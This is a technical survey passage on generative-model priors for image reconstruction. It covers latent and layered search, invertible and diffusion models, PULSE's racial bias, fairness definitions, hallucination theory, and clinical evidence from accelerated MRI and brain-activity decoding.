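The experiments divided a face generator at many layers and tuned a separate limit for each. Optimizing an intermediate vector of p values without a limit would require a number of measurements proportional to p. With the limit, the number is of order k log(·) + K² log p, where K sets the permitted distance and the first logarithm depends on how far the network can stretch distances. Increasing K reduces the representation error, but the number of measurements needed grows with K².

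When filling in missing pixels, this halved the reconstruction error of the best earlier latent search, with anywhere from 5% to 100% of pixels observed. In denoising, however, the more flexible generator reproduced the noise. Daras and colleagues countered this by adding random noise to each generated image before comparing it with the noisy one, so that the generator did not have to produce the noise itself. On one test image, this raised plain latent search from 19.89 to 21.38 dB and the layered search from 28.34 to 32.92 dB. The larger gain for the layered search suggests that it had been fitting more of the noise.

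Daras and colleagues also replaced the measurements with a different proxy, the output of an image classifier. Their search through a face generator then produced human faces resembling frogs, corals and goldfish. They presented this as a benefit of extending the range, but it also means that the extended range contained images far from ordinary faces, which a search could find given a suitable score.

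One reason is that training never constrained the intermediate vectors that the search visits. To address this, *Regularized Training of Intermediate Layers for Generative Models for Inverse Problems* (Gunn, Cocola and Hand, 2022) trained the network to produce realistic images both with and without random perturbations to its intermediate layers. This improved reconstruction by about 1.3 to 1.6 dB when the number of random measurements was 10% to 25% of the number of pixel values. There was no gain when only 1% of pixels were visible. All these tests were noiseless, so they do not show whether the extra training also reduces overfitting to noise.

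### Invertible generators

An invertible generator has as many latent coordinates as the image has pixel values, and every image corresponds to exactly one z. Its representation error is therefore zero. Asim, Daniels and colleagues (2019), in *Invertible generative models for inverse problems*, minimized

‖AG(z) − y‖² + γ‖z‖²,

where γ is now the weight of the penalty. For denoising, everything depends on this weight. If it is too low, the output reproduces the noise, and if it is too high, the output ignores the data. With a suitable weight, the method beat BM3D, a standard denoiser without a neural network, by almost 2 dB, which is about a third less squared error. The same penalty did not help a conventional generator, whose main problem was representation error.

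With fewer measurements (m) than pixels (n), many latent vectors fit the data equally well. Asim and colleagues got their best results with no penalty when they started the search at z = 0. For a linear generator, gradient descent from zero leads to the shortest latent vector that fits the data, which is also the most probable under a normal prior, so the starting point serves the same purpose as the penalty. For linear generators, they also bounded the expected squared error above and below in terms of the n − m directions in which the model's images vary least. This error does not saturate but shrinks to zero as m approaches n. In tests on faces, their network was more accurate than conventional generators over a wide range of measurement counts.

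Kelkar and colleagues found that, on detailed medical images, this freedom can produce noisy or distorted results. Their invertible network had six levels, and the latent coordinates that entered at some levels affected the image much less than others. When they set half the coordinates to zero, knee scans changed by a root mean squared error of only 0.0090. Keeping an eighth gave 0.0244, and keeping 3% gave 0.0518. They then reconstructed images by minimizing

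‖AG(z) − y‖² + μ · TV(G(z)),

with the less important coordinates fixed at zero. TV, or total variation, adds up the differences between neighboring pixels and so discourages grain. Fixing coordinates limits how much noise the network can fit, but it brings representation error back. When they released the coordinates afterwards to remove that error, the result improved only if they stopped early.

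Their comparison covers three of the approaches and a method that uses total variation without a generator. The figures are root mean squared errors, and the fractions show how much of the full scan data each method received.

| Method | Knee, 1/8 | Knee, 1/20 | Brain, 1/8 | Brain, 1/20 | Knee, scanner data, 1/4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation only | 0.0122 | 0.0178 | 0.0228 | 0.0473 | 0.0148 |
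| Plain latent search | 0.0381 | 0.0389 | 0.0721 | 0.0725 | 0.0283 |
| Adapted generator with total variation | 0.0099 | 0.0140 | 0.0148 | 0.0246 | 0.0142 |
| Invertible network, reduced latent vector | 0.0102 | 0.0147 | 0.0163 | 0.0262 | 0.0135 |

Plain latent search was the worst in every column. With two and a half times as much data, its error fell by only about 2% on knees and less than 1% on brains, while the error of total variation alone fell by 31% and 52%. The first four columns use simulated measurements with added noise. The invertible network did best in the last column, which uses data derived from real scans. In the simulated tests, it adjusted fewer than 33,000 numbers, compared with more than 23 million for the adapted generator. It took about 20 minutes per image, while the adapted generator took 120.

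### Diffusion models

Score-based models, which include diffusion models, also give some probability to every image, as Gunn and colleagues note, so an unusual image is improbable but not impossible. Suppose the log prior of the true image is D nats lower than that of a more typical one. By the posterior formula, the true image is still more probable if its misfit is smaller by more than 2s²D. Accurate measurements can therefore outweigh the prior, which they can never do when the range excludes the true image. But if the program assumes too low a noise level s, it will also treat noise as evidence for unusual detail.

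Recent methods have had to control this freedom. *Integrating Intermediate Layer Optimization and Projected Gradient Descent for Solving Inverse Problems* (2025) extends Daras and colleagues' layered search to diffusion models. It optimizes intermediate stages in turn and penalizes the squared length of an intermediate vector to avoid overfitting. In Jia and colleagues' 2026 experiments, too, the search could usually reach the true answer, and the difficulty was keeping out the noise.

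The theory is less advanced, since Lee and colleagues' 2026 guarantee covers only sparse signals. A larger set also does not help where the measurements contain no information. When Karan and colleagues cut large holes into photographs, every possible filling fit the data equally well, so the data could not correct an unrealistic one.

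## When the model was trained on the wrong data

A model may assign low probability to the true answer even when it can produce it. An invertible generator, for example, can produce any image but assigns higher probability to images like its training examples. If those examples came from the wrong population, the prior is misspecified, and searching a larger set of outputs does not correct it.

### A one-dimensional example

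Suppose we want to estimate a single number whose true value is 2, using a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1. An instrument takes m readings of it, each with independent normal noise of variance 1. The posterior mean is the sum of the readings divided by m + 1, so the prior acts like one extra reading of zero. Since the real readings average 2, this estimate is on average 2m/(m + 1).

| Measurements | Average estimate | Bias | Squared error with the prior | Squared error of the plain average |
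|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 | no estimate |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.25 | 1 |
| 9 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| 99 | 1.98 | 0.02 | 0.0103 | 0.0101 |

For this true value, the prior harms the estimate at every m, but the harm is negligible after 99 measurements. The harm does not shrink in a direction that the instrument never measures. If an image has a second coordinate whose true value is also 2, and no measurement depends on it, its estimate stays at 0 and its bias stays at 2.

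Correlations in the training data can make this worse. Suppose the two coordinates had a correlation of 0.9 in the training population, but the true values this time are 2 and −2. The program estimates the second coordinate as 0.9 times its estimate of the first. After one measurement of the first coordinate, the average estimate of the second is 0.9, an error of 2.9. After nine measurements, it is 1.62, an error of 3.62. A guess of zero would have an error of only 2, so more data about the first coordinate makes the estimate of the second worse.

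### PULSE and the photograph of Barack Obama

The best-known case of a biased prior in image reconstruction is *PULSE* (Menon, Damian and colleagues, 2020), a program that enlarges small pictures of faces. It searches the latent space of StyleGAN, a face generator that NVIDIA trained on photographs from Flickr. Starting from a random latent vector, the program generates a face, shrinks it to the size of the input, measures the difference, and adjusts the vector to reduce it. It repeats this for 100 steps, keeping the vector on a sphere at the typical distance from the origin. StyleGAN's ordinary latent vector of 512 numbers was not flexible enough to match the inputs, so *PULSE* uses a separate vector for each of the network's 18 layers and penalizes differences between them.

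At the largest scale, the input has 16 × 16 pixels and the output 1024 × 1024, so many different faces fit the same input. In a test at a smaller scale, 40 raters gave the results an average of 3.60 out of 5 for quality, close to the 3.74 they gave real photographs. The results were less accurate pixel by pixel than bicubic interpolation (22.01 dB against 23.40 dB), but Menon and colleagues were aiming for a realistic face that matched the input when shrunk, not for pixel accuracy.

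In June 2020 an easy-to-run version of the program spread online. The Verge's *What a machine learning tool that turns Obama white can (and can’t)* (2020) reports that when users gave it a pixelated but recognizable photograph of Barack Obama, it produced an image of a white man. Pixelated pictures of the actress Lucy Liu and the congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez also produced white faces. The PULSE team acknowledged on GitHub that the program produced white faces much more often than faces of people of color, and said it had probably inherited this bias from StyleGAN's training data. Vice's *This image of a white Barack Obama is AI's racial bias problem* reports that they also told a reporter the program invents imaginary people and does not recover the original face.

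Their paper examines four possible causes. One was that the sphere excluded people of color, but changing its radius had no apparent effect. Another was that the search failed more often for some groups, since the first public code did not report failed searches. On a more balanced set of faces, the program found a match for 79.2% of Black faces, 83.4% of white faces and between 87% and 90.2% for the other groups. White faces had the second-lowest rate, so failed searches do not explain a shift towards white faces. Extra random starts did not seem to help either. The remaining possibility was StyleGAN itself. They cite an earlier analysis in which 72.6% of its generated faces were white and 10.1% were Black.

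The artist Mario Klingemann disagreed and blamed the search method. He told The Verge that he had obtained more non-white faces from the same pixelated photograph and the same StyleGAN model by starting the search from different random points. His result conflicts with the PULSE team's own test of restarts, and neither side gave counts that would settle the disagreement. But his pictures show that StyleGAN could produce non-white faces for this input, so a limited range of outputs cannot be the whole explanation.

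The problem had not shown up on the standard benchmark because its photographs were of celebrities, almost 90% of them white, and the search had always found a match for these.

### Sampling instead of picking the best answer

Even a prior with the right proportions can produce this pattern. Jalal, Karmalkar and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness for Image Generation with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes*, explain why with an example about cats and dogs. Suppose 80% of the animals are dogs, and a blurry picture is twice as probable if the animal is a cat. The posterior odds are 0.8 to 0.4 (0.2 × 2), or two to one for a dog. A program that always returns the more probable species will return a dog, and if no picture is more than twice as probable for a cat, it will never return a cat. Posterior sampling, which draws an answer at random from the posterior, returns a cat for this picture one time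 in three.

The researchers tested this with a generator trained on 20% cats and 80% dogs. The test set had the same proportions, with 125 cats and 500 dogs, so any further imbalance in the results came from the algorithm. PULSE also favored dogs, the majority, even though it does not calculate the most probable species.

| Input size | Method | Cats returned as dogs (of 125) | Dogs returned as cats (of 500) |
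|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 | PULSE | 113 | 58 |
| 1 × 1 | Posterior sampling | 102 | 106 |
| 8 × 8 | PULSE | 101 | 10 |
| 8 × 8 | Posterior sampling | 70 | 59 |

A single pixel contains almost no information about the species, so a sampler has to guess in proportion to the prior. It should get about 125 × 0.8 = 100 cats and 500 × 0.2 = 100 dogs wrong, and the actual counts were close to that. With 8 × 8 pixels, PULSE turned 81% of the cats into dogs and only 2% of the dogs into cats. With the proportions reversed, it got 123 of the 125 dogs and one of the 500 cats wrong.

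However, posterior sampling made more errors in total than PULSE with 8 × 8 pixels, 129 against 111. Its error rate was also still much higher for the minority, at 56% for cats and 12% for dogs. Whether that is fair depends on the definition of fairness, and Jalal and colleagues compare four. In these definitions, x* is the true image, x̂ the reconstruction and y the measurements.

- *Representation demographic parity* requires the probability that x̂ belongs to the same group as x* to be equal for every group.
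- *Proportional representation* requires each group to be as common among the reconstructions as among the true images.
- *Conditional proportional representation* requires this for every possible y, so that among all the people whose photographs shrink to the same few pixels, the outputs have the right proportions.
- *Symmetric pairwise error* requires as many members of group A to come back as group B as the reverse.

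Posterior sampling with the correct prior satisfies the last three. It is also the only algorithm that achieves conditional proportional representation for every grouping without knowing the groups in advance. This matters for race, where people disagree about the categories. Demographic parity cannot hold for every grouping unless reconstruction is perfect. It also conflicts with proportional representation whenever one group is a majority and the measurements cannot fully separate it from the others. For two groups, a designer can achieve parity by sampling from a prior that gives them equal weight. This requires group labels and, unless the groups are equally common, a prior that is deliberately wrong about the population.

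The guarantees fail if the prior is wrong by accident. Suppose half of the real animals are cats but the prior still puts the share at 20%. If the picture is uninformative, posterior sampling would turn 80% of the cats into dogs and 20% of the dogs into cats. Sampling this way avoids the extra bias of favoring the most probable answer, but it reproduces any bias in the training data. None of the four definitions covers image quality, so a method could satisfy them all and still give one group worse pictures.

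### Tests on unfamiliar images

A mismatched prior can do surprisingly well when measurements carry more information. Asim and colleagues trained their invertible network on celebrity photographs and tested it on a more varied set of faces. A conventional generator trained on the same photographs removed a man's glasses and beard, and failed completely on features rare in the training set, such as darker skin. The invertible network preserved these features when it had enough measurements.

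They then tested the face network on images of a car, a house door and butterfly wings. Using 2,500 random measurements of an image with 12,288 pixel values, it reconstructed these images better than Lasso did. It had apparently learned something general about photographs, perhaps that smooth regions end in sharp edges. But when they hid part of the image instead, the reconstructions got worse as the images became less like faces.

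Asim and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because, under random measurements, the other candidates that fit the data look like the true image plus noise, so the prior only has to rank a real photograph above a noisy one. On their account, a missing rectangle leaves many noise-free candidates, and choosing between them requires knowing what doors or butterflies look like. Unfamiliar images also caused numerical problems, because the search moved into parts of latent space where the network's outputs could grow extremely large.

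Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) provides a more practical test. A scanner records an image's spatial frequencies, and a faster scan records fewer of them. In *Robust Compressed Sensing MRI with Deep Generative Priors* (2021), Jalal, Arvinte and colleagues trained a diffusion-type model on 14,539 brain images and used posterior sampling to reconstruct images of knees and abdomens. They report that Darestani, Chaudhari and Heckel had previously concluded that every method deteriorated sharply when the body part changed.

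The brain model did better than that conclusion suggests. Three experts ranked three methods' reconstructions of ten scans per body part, with 1 as the best rank. MoDL is a network that learns reconstruction directly from brain scans, and ConvDecoder is one with no prior training.

| Body part | Brain model with posterior sampling | MoDL | ConvDecoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knee | 1.17 | 1.87 | 2.97 |
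| Abdomen | 1.97 | 1.87 | 2.17 |
| Brain | 1.93 | 2.00 | 2.07 |

The differences for abdomens and brains are too small to separate the methods, and there were only three raters. The brain model also recovered a torn knee cartilage from a scan four times faster than normal, although its training data included no such injury. However, its numerical scores were not the best on knee scans that suppress the signal from fat. On another set of knee scans, Jalal and colleagues found no statistical difference between their method, which uses a learned prior, and a standard one that only assumes sparsity.

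These scans were also fairly informative, because an MRI machine has several receiving coils that, at modest speeds, can together record as many numbers as the image has pixels. All the tests used full scans with some data removed afterwards, which may be easier to work with than scans that were fast to begin with.

Denoising is an even more favorable case because the instrument measures every pixel. In *VibrantLeaves*, Achddou, Gousseau and colleagues (2025) trained image restorers on synthetic pictures made of overlapping random shapes with simple textures and blur. The pictures contain no recognizable objects, although their colors come from real photographs. The researchers did this because restorers absorb biases from photographs and can add details that were not in the original. On average, denoisers trained on the synthetic pictures scored 0.72 dB lower than denoisers trained on natural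 images, which means about 18% more squared error. The gap was much larger for an earlier version that used flat-colored disks. The small gap for the newer pictures suggests that a denoiser needs mostly general knowledge of edges and textures, which many training sets can supply. It gives little reason to expect a similarly small gap when most of the picture is missing.

### How much mismatch posterior sampling tolerates

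Jalal and colleagues also proved that posterior sampling can work with a badly mismatched prior if the prior contains a component, with a share w of its total probability, that closely matches the true population. The match is close if images from the component can be paired with images from the population so that the two images in each pair are at most a distance ε apart. The theorem allows a small fraction δ of the true population to be outliers with no match.

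Let the measurement matrix consist of independent normal random numbers, and let the noise vector have typical length σ, at least of the order of ε. Posterior sampling then returns an image within a constant times ε + σ of the truth, except with probability about δ, once the number of measurements is at least of order

log(1/w) + log N.

Here N is the number of balls of radius σ needed to cover nearly all of the true population or nearly all of the prior, whichever takes fewer.

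The requirement is mild because the number of extra measurements grows only with log(1/w). Each random measurement tends to multiply the evidence for images near the truth relative to distant ones, so the evidence grows exponentially with the number of measurements while the prior odds stay fixed. If the brain model gives abdomens a probability w of one in a million, log(1/w) is about 14, which the constant in the proof converts to about 55 extra measurements. A probability of one in a trillion requires about 111. If w is zero, the true answer is outside the range and no number of measurements is enough.

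The theorem guarantees only poor accuracy. The constants in its proof allow an error of more than 60 times σ, so the theorem is more useful for showing how the number of measurements grows than for predicting the error of a real reconstruction.

The theorem's main restriction is that it requires a random matrix. Every row of such a matrix mixes all the pixels, so every direction in which two images can differ has some effect on the data. Jalal and colleagues warn that the result does not extend to frequency measurements in general. If the true images and the prior's images each contain only a few frequencies, a scanner that measures other frequencies will usually record nothing about either, and the data cannot move the sampler from the prior's images to the true ones. The theorem therefore does not explain their success with MRI.

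Enough good measurements will overrule a bad prior in the one-dimensional example and under random measurements. In general, though, the new measurements must cover the directions in which the prior is wrong. For example, averaging a thousand identically framed 16 × 16 photographs of a face removes the noise but adds no detail finer than those pixels.

A mismatched prior is also riskier when the program lacks information about which part of the object was measured. *Position-Blind Ptychography* (Welker, Kuger and colleagues, 2026) studies an X-ray method in which each pulse illuminates part of a tiny particle and destroys the particle. The program has many diffraction patterns from identical particles but no record of which part the beam hit each time, so it must estimate the positions and the image together. In simulations, reconstruction was reliable in all but the hardest setting, given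 a suitable beam and a strong prior. Because the method depends on the prior, one that favors the wrong image could also lead the program to the wrong positions, and data interpreted with those positions might then appear to support the image.

### Detecting and correcting a mismatch

When a prior allows every image, the reconstruction may fit the measurements well and still be biased, so the misfit is a weaker test of such a prior than of one that allows only a limited range of images.

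A better check compares the measurements with what the prior predicted before they were taken. In the one-dimensional example, the prior and the noise together predict readings with mean 0 and variance 2. A single reading of 2 is only 1.4 standard deviations from zero, so one patient can't show whether the prior is wrong or the patient is unusual. If 100 patients all have a true value of 2, their average reading will be about 14 standard deviations from the prediction, and the mismatch is obvious. But the check covers only what the instrument measures, so a hospital's prior could pass on every recorded frequency and still be wrong about the others.

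Correcting the prior requires information from another source. Jalal and colleagues proposed adding a small, varied set of images to the training data, but did not test this. Abu Hussein and colleagues adjusted the generator to a single image using only that image's measurements, which provide no direct information about the null space.

Another approach changes how the solver uses the prior. Jin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-Aware Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems via Robust Prior Updates*, start from a solver that alternates between a diffusion model step and a correction towards the measurements. Before taking the model's step, their version moves the image slightly in the opposite direction and computes a new step from there. It then applies the new step to the image as it was before the move. This is meant to avoid steps that depend on small, incidental details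 of the current image.

On faces with a large square missing, human judges preferred the new version in 91.9% of comparisons, excluding ties. The method targets details that the measurements do not support, whatever their cause, but it does not test whether the training population was right. A model trained mostly on white faces may produce the same features from both starting points, and the extra step would then leave the bias in place.

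## Errors that look like real content

When an unrestricted search fails, the result often looks like static or streaks, so a viewer can see that something went wrong. A program restricted to realistic outputs can't return static, so its mistakes look like faces, digits or brains. The white man that PULSE produced from Barack Obama's photograph looked like a real person, and viewers recognized the error only because they knew who was in the original.

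Researchers use the term *hallucination* for realistic content that a method adds but the true object lacks. Jin and colleagues also apply it to visible artifacts, which a viewer can often spot in the output alone. Restricting the search removes many of these artifacts but leaves the plausible errors, which are harder to catch because they show up only on comparison with the true image.

### Two pictures with the same measurements

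Suppose a picture is a row of four pixels, and a camera records only the average of the first two and the average of the last two.

| Picture | Pixels | Readings |
|---|---|---|
| Bright stripe | 0, 8, 8, 0 | 4, 4 |
| Dark stripe | 8, 0, 0, 8 | 4, 4 |
| Even grey | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4, 4 |
| Speckle | 7, 1, 5, 3 | 4, 4 |

If the camera reads 4 and 4, all four pictures have a misfit of zero. The two stripes differ by (8, −8, −8, 8), which averages to zero within each pair and so lies in the null space. If the true picture is the dark stripe, a program that returns the bright one gets every pixel wrong and still fits the data perfectly.

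A generator trained on stripes would exclude both the speckle and the even grey. Excluding the grey can double the error, because the grey is at a distance of 8 from each stripe, while the wrong stripe is at a distance of 16 from the right one. The grey picture is also visibly blurred, so a viewer can tell that the camera did not record the detail. A stripe looks equally sharp whether it is right or wrong.

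### Measured and null components

*On hallucinations in tomographic image reconstruction* (Bhadra, Kelkar and colleagues, 2020) splits every image into a part the instrument records reliably and a part it does not. The bright stripe, for example, is the sum of a measured component (4, 4, 4, 4) and a null component (−4, 4, 4, −4).

Real instruments also record some patterns very weakly. If the reading is a hundredth as large as the pattern, recovering the pattern means multiplying the reading by 100, which multiplies the noise by 100 as well. Bhadra and colleagues set a limit on this amplification. Patterns that exceed it go into a *generalized null space*, together with those that the instrument misses entirely. Let B be the matrix that recovers the remaining patterns from the readings. Then

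x_meas = BAx and x_null = x − BAx.

They use this split to define two *hallucination maps* of a reconstruction x̂. The first compares the measured component of x̂ with By, the image that the data alone support. A large difference means the prior has altered something the instrument recorded reliably. The second compares the null component of x̂ with that of the true object. If the true object has the dark stripe and the program returns the bright one, the first map is zero everywhere and the second contains the whole error.

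An ordinary error map, which subtracts the true image from the reconstruction, mixes errors caused by the prior with errors caused by noise or a faulty model of the instrument. In some of the paper's simulations, such maps were not enough to reveal the false structures that mattered for a particular task. A hospital could compute only the first hallucination map for a real patient, because the second requires the true object. That first map covers the part of the image that the data already constrain.

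### Limits on the size of a false detail

*On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues, 2026) examines how large a false detail can be when the true image is unknown. It starts with a set M of realistic images and assumes that the noise vector is shorter than some length ε. The *feasible set* of a measurement y contains every image in M that could have produced y with such noise. Its diameter is the largest distance between any two of these images.

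Their main results assume that the reconstruction is realistic, meaning it belongs to M. Most also assume that it is consistent, meaning ‖Ax̂ − y‖ is less than ε. If both hold, the reconstruction and the true image belong to the same feasible set, so the error cannot exceed that set's diameter. The largest diameter over all measurements is the *worst-case kernel size*, and no false detail can be larger than that. For every method, the worst-case error is at least half the worst-case kernel size, because no output can be close to both of two images that are far apart. If M contains only the two stripes and there is no noise, the worst-case kernel size is 16. The even grey achieves the minimum worst-case error of 8, but it is not realistic.

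Consistency rules out any false detail that the instrument would have recorded clearly. Suppose the true image is x and the method returns x + d. Both must fit the data y to within ε, so their noiseless measurements can differ by at most 2ε. A consistent method therefore cannot add a false tumor that would have changed the data by more than 2ε.

Iagaru and colleagues call this error *detail transfer*. They prove that a realistic, consistent method transfers d to x exactly when it is sufficiently accurate on x + d under the corresponding noise. For example, a program that always recovers the bright stripe from the readings 4 and 4 must also turn dark stripes into bright ones, so its accuracy on one image causes its error on the other. This equivalence also makes the error easier to test for, because a tester can check the method's accuracy on x + d without knowing whether a given patient's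 true image is x.

A further theorem shows that small hallucinations are unavoidable for many methods. It applies to any consistent method whose outputs for y all lie within a distance η of each other, where η is less than half the diameter of the feasible set. Any method that returns a single image meets this condition. By the triangle inequality, every output is at least half the diameter away from one of the two feasible images that are farthest apart. If that image is the true one, the output contains a false detail of at least size η.

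The same conclusion holds for a method that is too stable, meaning its output stays within η of one image when noise changes the measurement. Developers often add noise during training to make a network stable, but the theorem implies that this does not protect against hallucinations.

These are worst-case results, so they show that some possible truth leads to a hallucination but not how often that happens. If one picture in a million has a dark stripe, a program that always returns the bright stripe is almost always right, but the theorem gives the same result as when half of all pictures have one. A good prior can make hallucinations rare without changing either limit.

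The upper limit also depends on M. If M leaves out a patient's disease, the true image is not in the feasible set, and the false detail can exceed the limit. There is also no general way to verify that an output belongs to M. Iagaru and colleagues note that existing guarantees cover only particular networks, inputs or types of problem.

### Estimating the limits from data

To estimate the diameter for a measurement y, their algorithm computes the noiseless measurement of every example image, keeps the images whose measurements are within ε of y, and finds the largest distance between any two of them. With more examples, the estimate approaches the true diameter from below. A large estimate is therefore a warning, but a small one may only mean the data set has too few examples.

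They first tested this on handwritten digits, which they blurred and shrank from 28 × 28 to 12 × 12 pixels. They left the digits 1, 3 and 4 out of the training data and trained the same network three times, with noise of length 0, 0.3 and 0.6. Without noise, the network produced no hallucinations on the first 100 test images. With noise of 0.3 it altered some digits, and with 0.6 it altered them more often and more severely. These amounts of noise are small compared with a typical image but similar to the distance between the closest shrunken digits, which is 0.2 to 0.4.

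In one case, the network trained with the most noise turned a 4 into a 9. When the researchers shrank that 9 and added noise in 50 different ways, the network's outputs stayed closer to the 9 than to the 4. The network was therefore consistently accurate on the false image, as the theorem predicts. The lack of 4s in the training data did not cause the error by itself, because the network trained without noise accurately reconstructed the digits missing from the data.

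Without noise, the estimated worst-case kernel size was zero because no two digits in the data set have exactly the same shrunken version. This result is specific to these digits, since the shrinking operation still has a null space and other plausible digits could differ by a vector in it.

Brain scans were harder to test. Even with more than 16,500 images, the researchers found no two whose measurements were close enough to treat the difference as noise. They therefore created pairs by hand:

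1. Take a detail from one scan and choose where to put it in another.
2. Keep only the part of the detail that lies in the null space.
3. Blend this part into the second scan.
4. Check whether the new scan still looks realistic.

If an altered scan looks realistic and produces almost the same data as the original, both scans are plausible explanations of that data. The researchers tested this on scans with one-eighth of the usual measurements, using a standard reconstruction network. They added blood vessels to one scan, removed them from another and added a cyst to a third. The altered scans looked realistic, but the changes did not appear in the network's reconstructions, so the network would have left out the cyst even if the patient had really had it.

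Much of a larger mass, however, lay outside the null space, so the part they could paste looked quite unlike the original. A consistent method could not have invented the whole mass.

In a numerical test, researchers replaced the ventricle, a fluid-filled space in the middle of the brain, in 2,000 scans and kept 1,686 suitable pairs of original and altered images. The network's worst-case error was usually more than half the distance between the two images in a pair, but of the same order of magnitude. It sometimes exceeded the full distance, because two images do not represent the whole feasible set.

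The researchers cut 179 pairs of satellite images into more than 160,000 small patches, which gave them enough data for an automatic search. The task was to sharpen images from 10 meters per pixel to 2.5. On these patches, a diffusion model's error was close to the theoretical minimum, which suggests that it returned blurred compromises like the even grey in the stripe example. Looking at each patch alone may exaggerate the ambiguity, because the search could propose farmland in the middle of a forest, which the surrounding image makes unlikely.

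### Evidence from hospital scanners

Deep Resolve Boost, a product of the scanner manufacturer Siemens Healthineers, uses a neural network to reconstruct MRI scans from fewer measurements. Hakim, Rohner and colleagues, quoted by Iagaru and colleagues, compared these accelerated scans with standard scans of the brain. Image quality was good or fair in 94.5% of cases, and unchanged or better than the standard scan in 95.7% of sequences. But 84.8% of the accelerated sequences contained new artifacts, and existing artifacts were more pronounced in 27.3%. Structures such as the hippocampus and brainstem were also less clearly outlined. In two patients, new marks in the temporal lobes could have been mistaken for disease, but other scans from the same examinations confirmed there were no lesions.

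Iagaru and colleagues cite this as evidence that hallucinations are common in MRI. However, the 84.8% figure counts artifacts, many of which do not look like anatomy or disease, so it does not mean that 84.8% of sequences contained a false lesion. The figures do show that a sequence can be rated high quality and still contain new errors.

*Deep Learning Reconstruction of Accelerated MRI* (Bosbach, Merdes et al., 2024), a case report, describes a plausible false lesion in more detail. The researchers scanned the painful hip of a 30-year-old man twice, once conventionally and once with the same Siemens product. The faster scan took 2 minutes 3 seconds instead of 3 minutes 3 seconds. It showed cartilage peeling away from the bone and a diffuse cartilage defect, but the joint looked intact on the conventional scan, which the researchers treated as the truth. The false defect continued through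 at least 11 consecutive images, so a radiologist could not have dismissed it as a flaw in a single image. But the case does not show how much the network contributed to the error, because the scans also differed in averaging and resolution, and the conventional scan had the coarser resolution.

Zeller explains in *Helpful Hints for Using Deep Learning Image Reconstruction* that the manufacturer's built-in constraints force the output to match the raw measurements, and that the network tends to smooth regions that would otherwise be very noisy. He warns that the smooth appearance can mislead staff who trained on conventional images. The constraints protect the measured component, but the network still determines the null component.

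Other clinical comparisons are more reassuring. In *Deep learning MRI halves scan time and preserves image quality* (2025), raters comparing artifacts had no significant preference between accelerated and conventional scans. The researchers found vertical bands that appeared only with the accelerated method, but no clear case in which the method hid disease. *Multidisciplinary, Clinical Assessment of Accelerated Deep-Learning MRI Protocols* examined 33 patients within 48 hours of brain-tumor surgery. The accelerated images received higher quality scores, but on the weaker of two scanners they occasionally changed raters' judgment about whether any tumor remained.

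The risk probably depends on how much data the scan omits. Haller et al. (2025) warn in *The current status of AI accelerated MRI techniques in clinical use* that lesions may appear or disappear at very high acceleration. It is still unclear whether such errors harm patients. The systematic review *The scientific evidence of commercial AI products for MRI acceleration* found no study of reconstruction from raw data that prospectively demonstrated an effect on patient outcomes.

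### Images reconstructed from brain activity

When the data contain very little information, a realistic generator can make a method appear to work much better than it does. *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity* (Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues, 2024) exam ​ines programs that use a brain scan to try to recreate the picture a person is looking at. The scan measures activity in thousands of small volumes called voxels. One component translates this activity into latent features, and a generator turns the features into an image.

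Shirakawa and colleagues tested two recent methods, StableDiffusionReconstruction and Brain-Diffuser, which both use text-to-image diffusion models. The methods captured much of the content of the pictures in the data set from the original studies. The researchers then trained and tested them on another data set, designed to avoid overlap between training and test pictures. Because the methods need text descriptions for training, the researchers collected five for every training picture.

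The outputs still looked realistic, but they matched the true pictures much less closely. Even when the person had looked at a simple geometric shape, the methods produced a realistic image that looked little like it. An older method without a text-guided generator gave faithful results on both data sets, so the new data set did contain usable information about the pictures.

One of the original studies had also generated five images for each test picture and presented the one most similar to the true picture. To test what this selection could achieve alone, Shirakawa and colleagues shuffled the values of each voxel separately across the test pictures, which destroyed the connection between the brain activity and what the person had seen. Choosing the best of five images generated from the shuffled data still gave convincing results.

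Selection greatly raises the chance of success. If a generator produces a suitable image one time in five by chance, at least one of five independent attempts will be suitable with probability 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. The selection also uses the true picture, which would not be available to someone trying to find out what a person was seeing.

Shirakawa and colleagues conclude that the methods mostly identify which familiar category a picture belongs to, and the generator then produces a realistic but invented example. They attribute part of the problem to what they call *output dimension collapse*. The original training pictures fall into a limited number of clusters, and a regression trained on clustered features tends to return only combinations of those features. In their simulations, prediction of new content improved with more training clusters.

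They recommend training on diverse data, testing on pictures unlike the training examples, and testing each component separately. For instance, one can give the generator a picture's true latent features and see whether it recovers the picture. If it can't, better brain measurements will not help. They caution against relying only on identification scores, which measure whether an output resembles the right picture more than others. A method can score well by getting the category right and inventing everything else.

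### What the available checks detect

One way to handle ambiguity is to draw many samples from the posterior and map how much each pixel varies. In the stripe example, if both stripes are equally likely under the prior, about half the samples will be bright and half dark. Every pixel then has a standard deviation of about 4, which correctly indicates that the data do not determine it. The theorem that hallucinations are unavoidable also does not apply to a sampler whose outputs vary this much. But if the software shows a doctor only one sample, the doctor cannot see this variation.

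The map measures uncertainty under the model's prior, which may be wrong. Suppose half of all pictures have dark stripes, but the prior gives them a probability of one in a thousand. Then 20 samples have a 98% chance of all being bright, in which case the map will show no variation even though the answer is wrong half the time. Iagaru and colleagues warn that sampling can present hallucinations as confident results in this way. A pixel map also doesn't show how the pixels' uncertainties are connected, so it would show that all four pixels are uncertain but not that only two pictures are possible.

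Other methods compare the posterior with the prior to find where the data made no difference. Here the bright stripe has a probability of 99.9% both before and after the measurement, so the comparison correctly shows that the program's confidence comes entirely from the prior. But the comparison can mislead when coordinates are correlated. In the earlier example, measuring the first of two correlated coordinates changed the estimate of the second, even though no measurement depended on the second. The comparison would show this change, which could make the result look supported by the data.

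Because pasting details into the null space does not rely on the generator's probabilities, it can expose a plausible alternative that the prior wrongly treats as nearly impossible. But someone has to think of the right detail, so the procedure would not help with a disease that nobody thought to test for. They also have to find an example of the detail and judge whether the altered image is realistic. The procedure also requires a known, linear model of the instrument.

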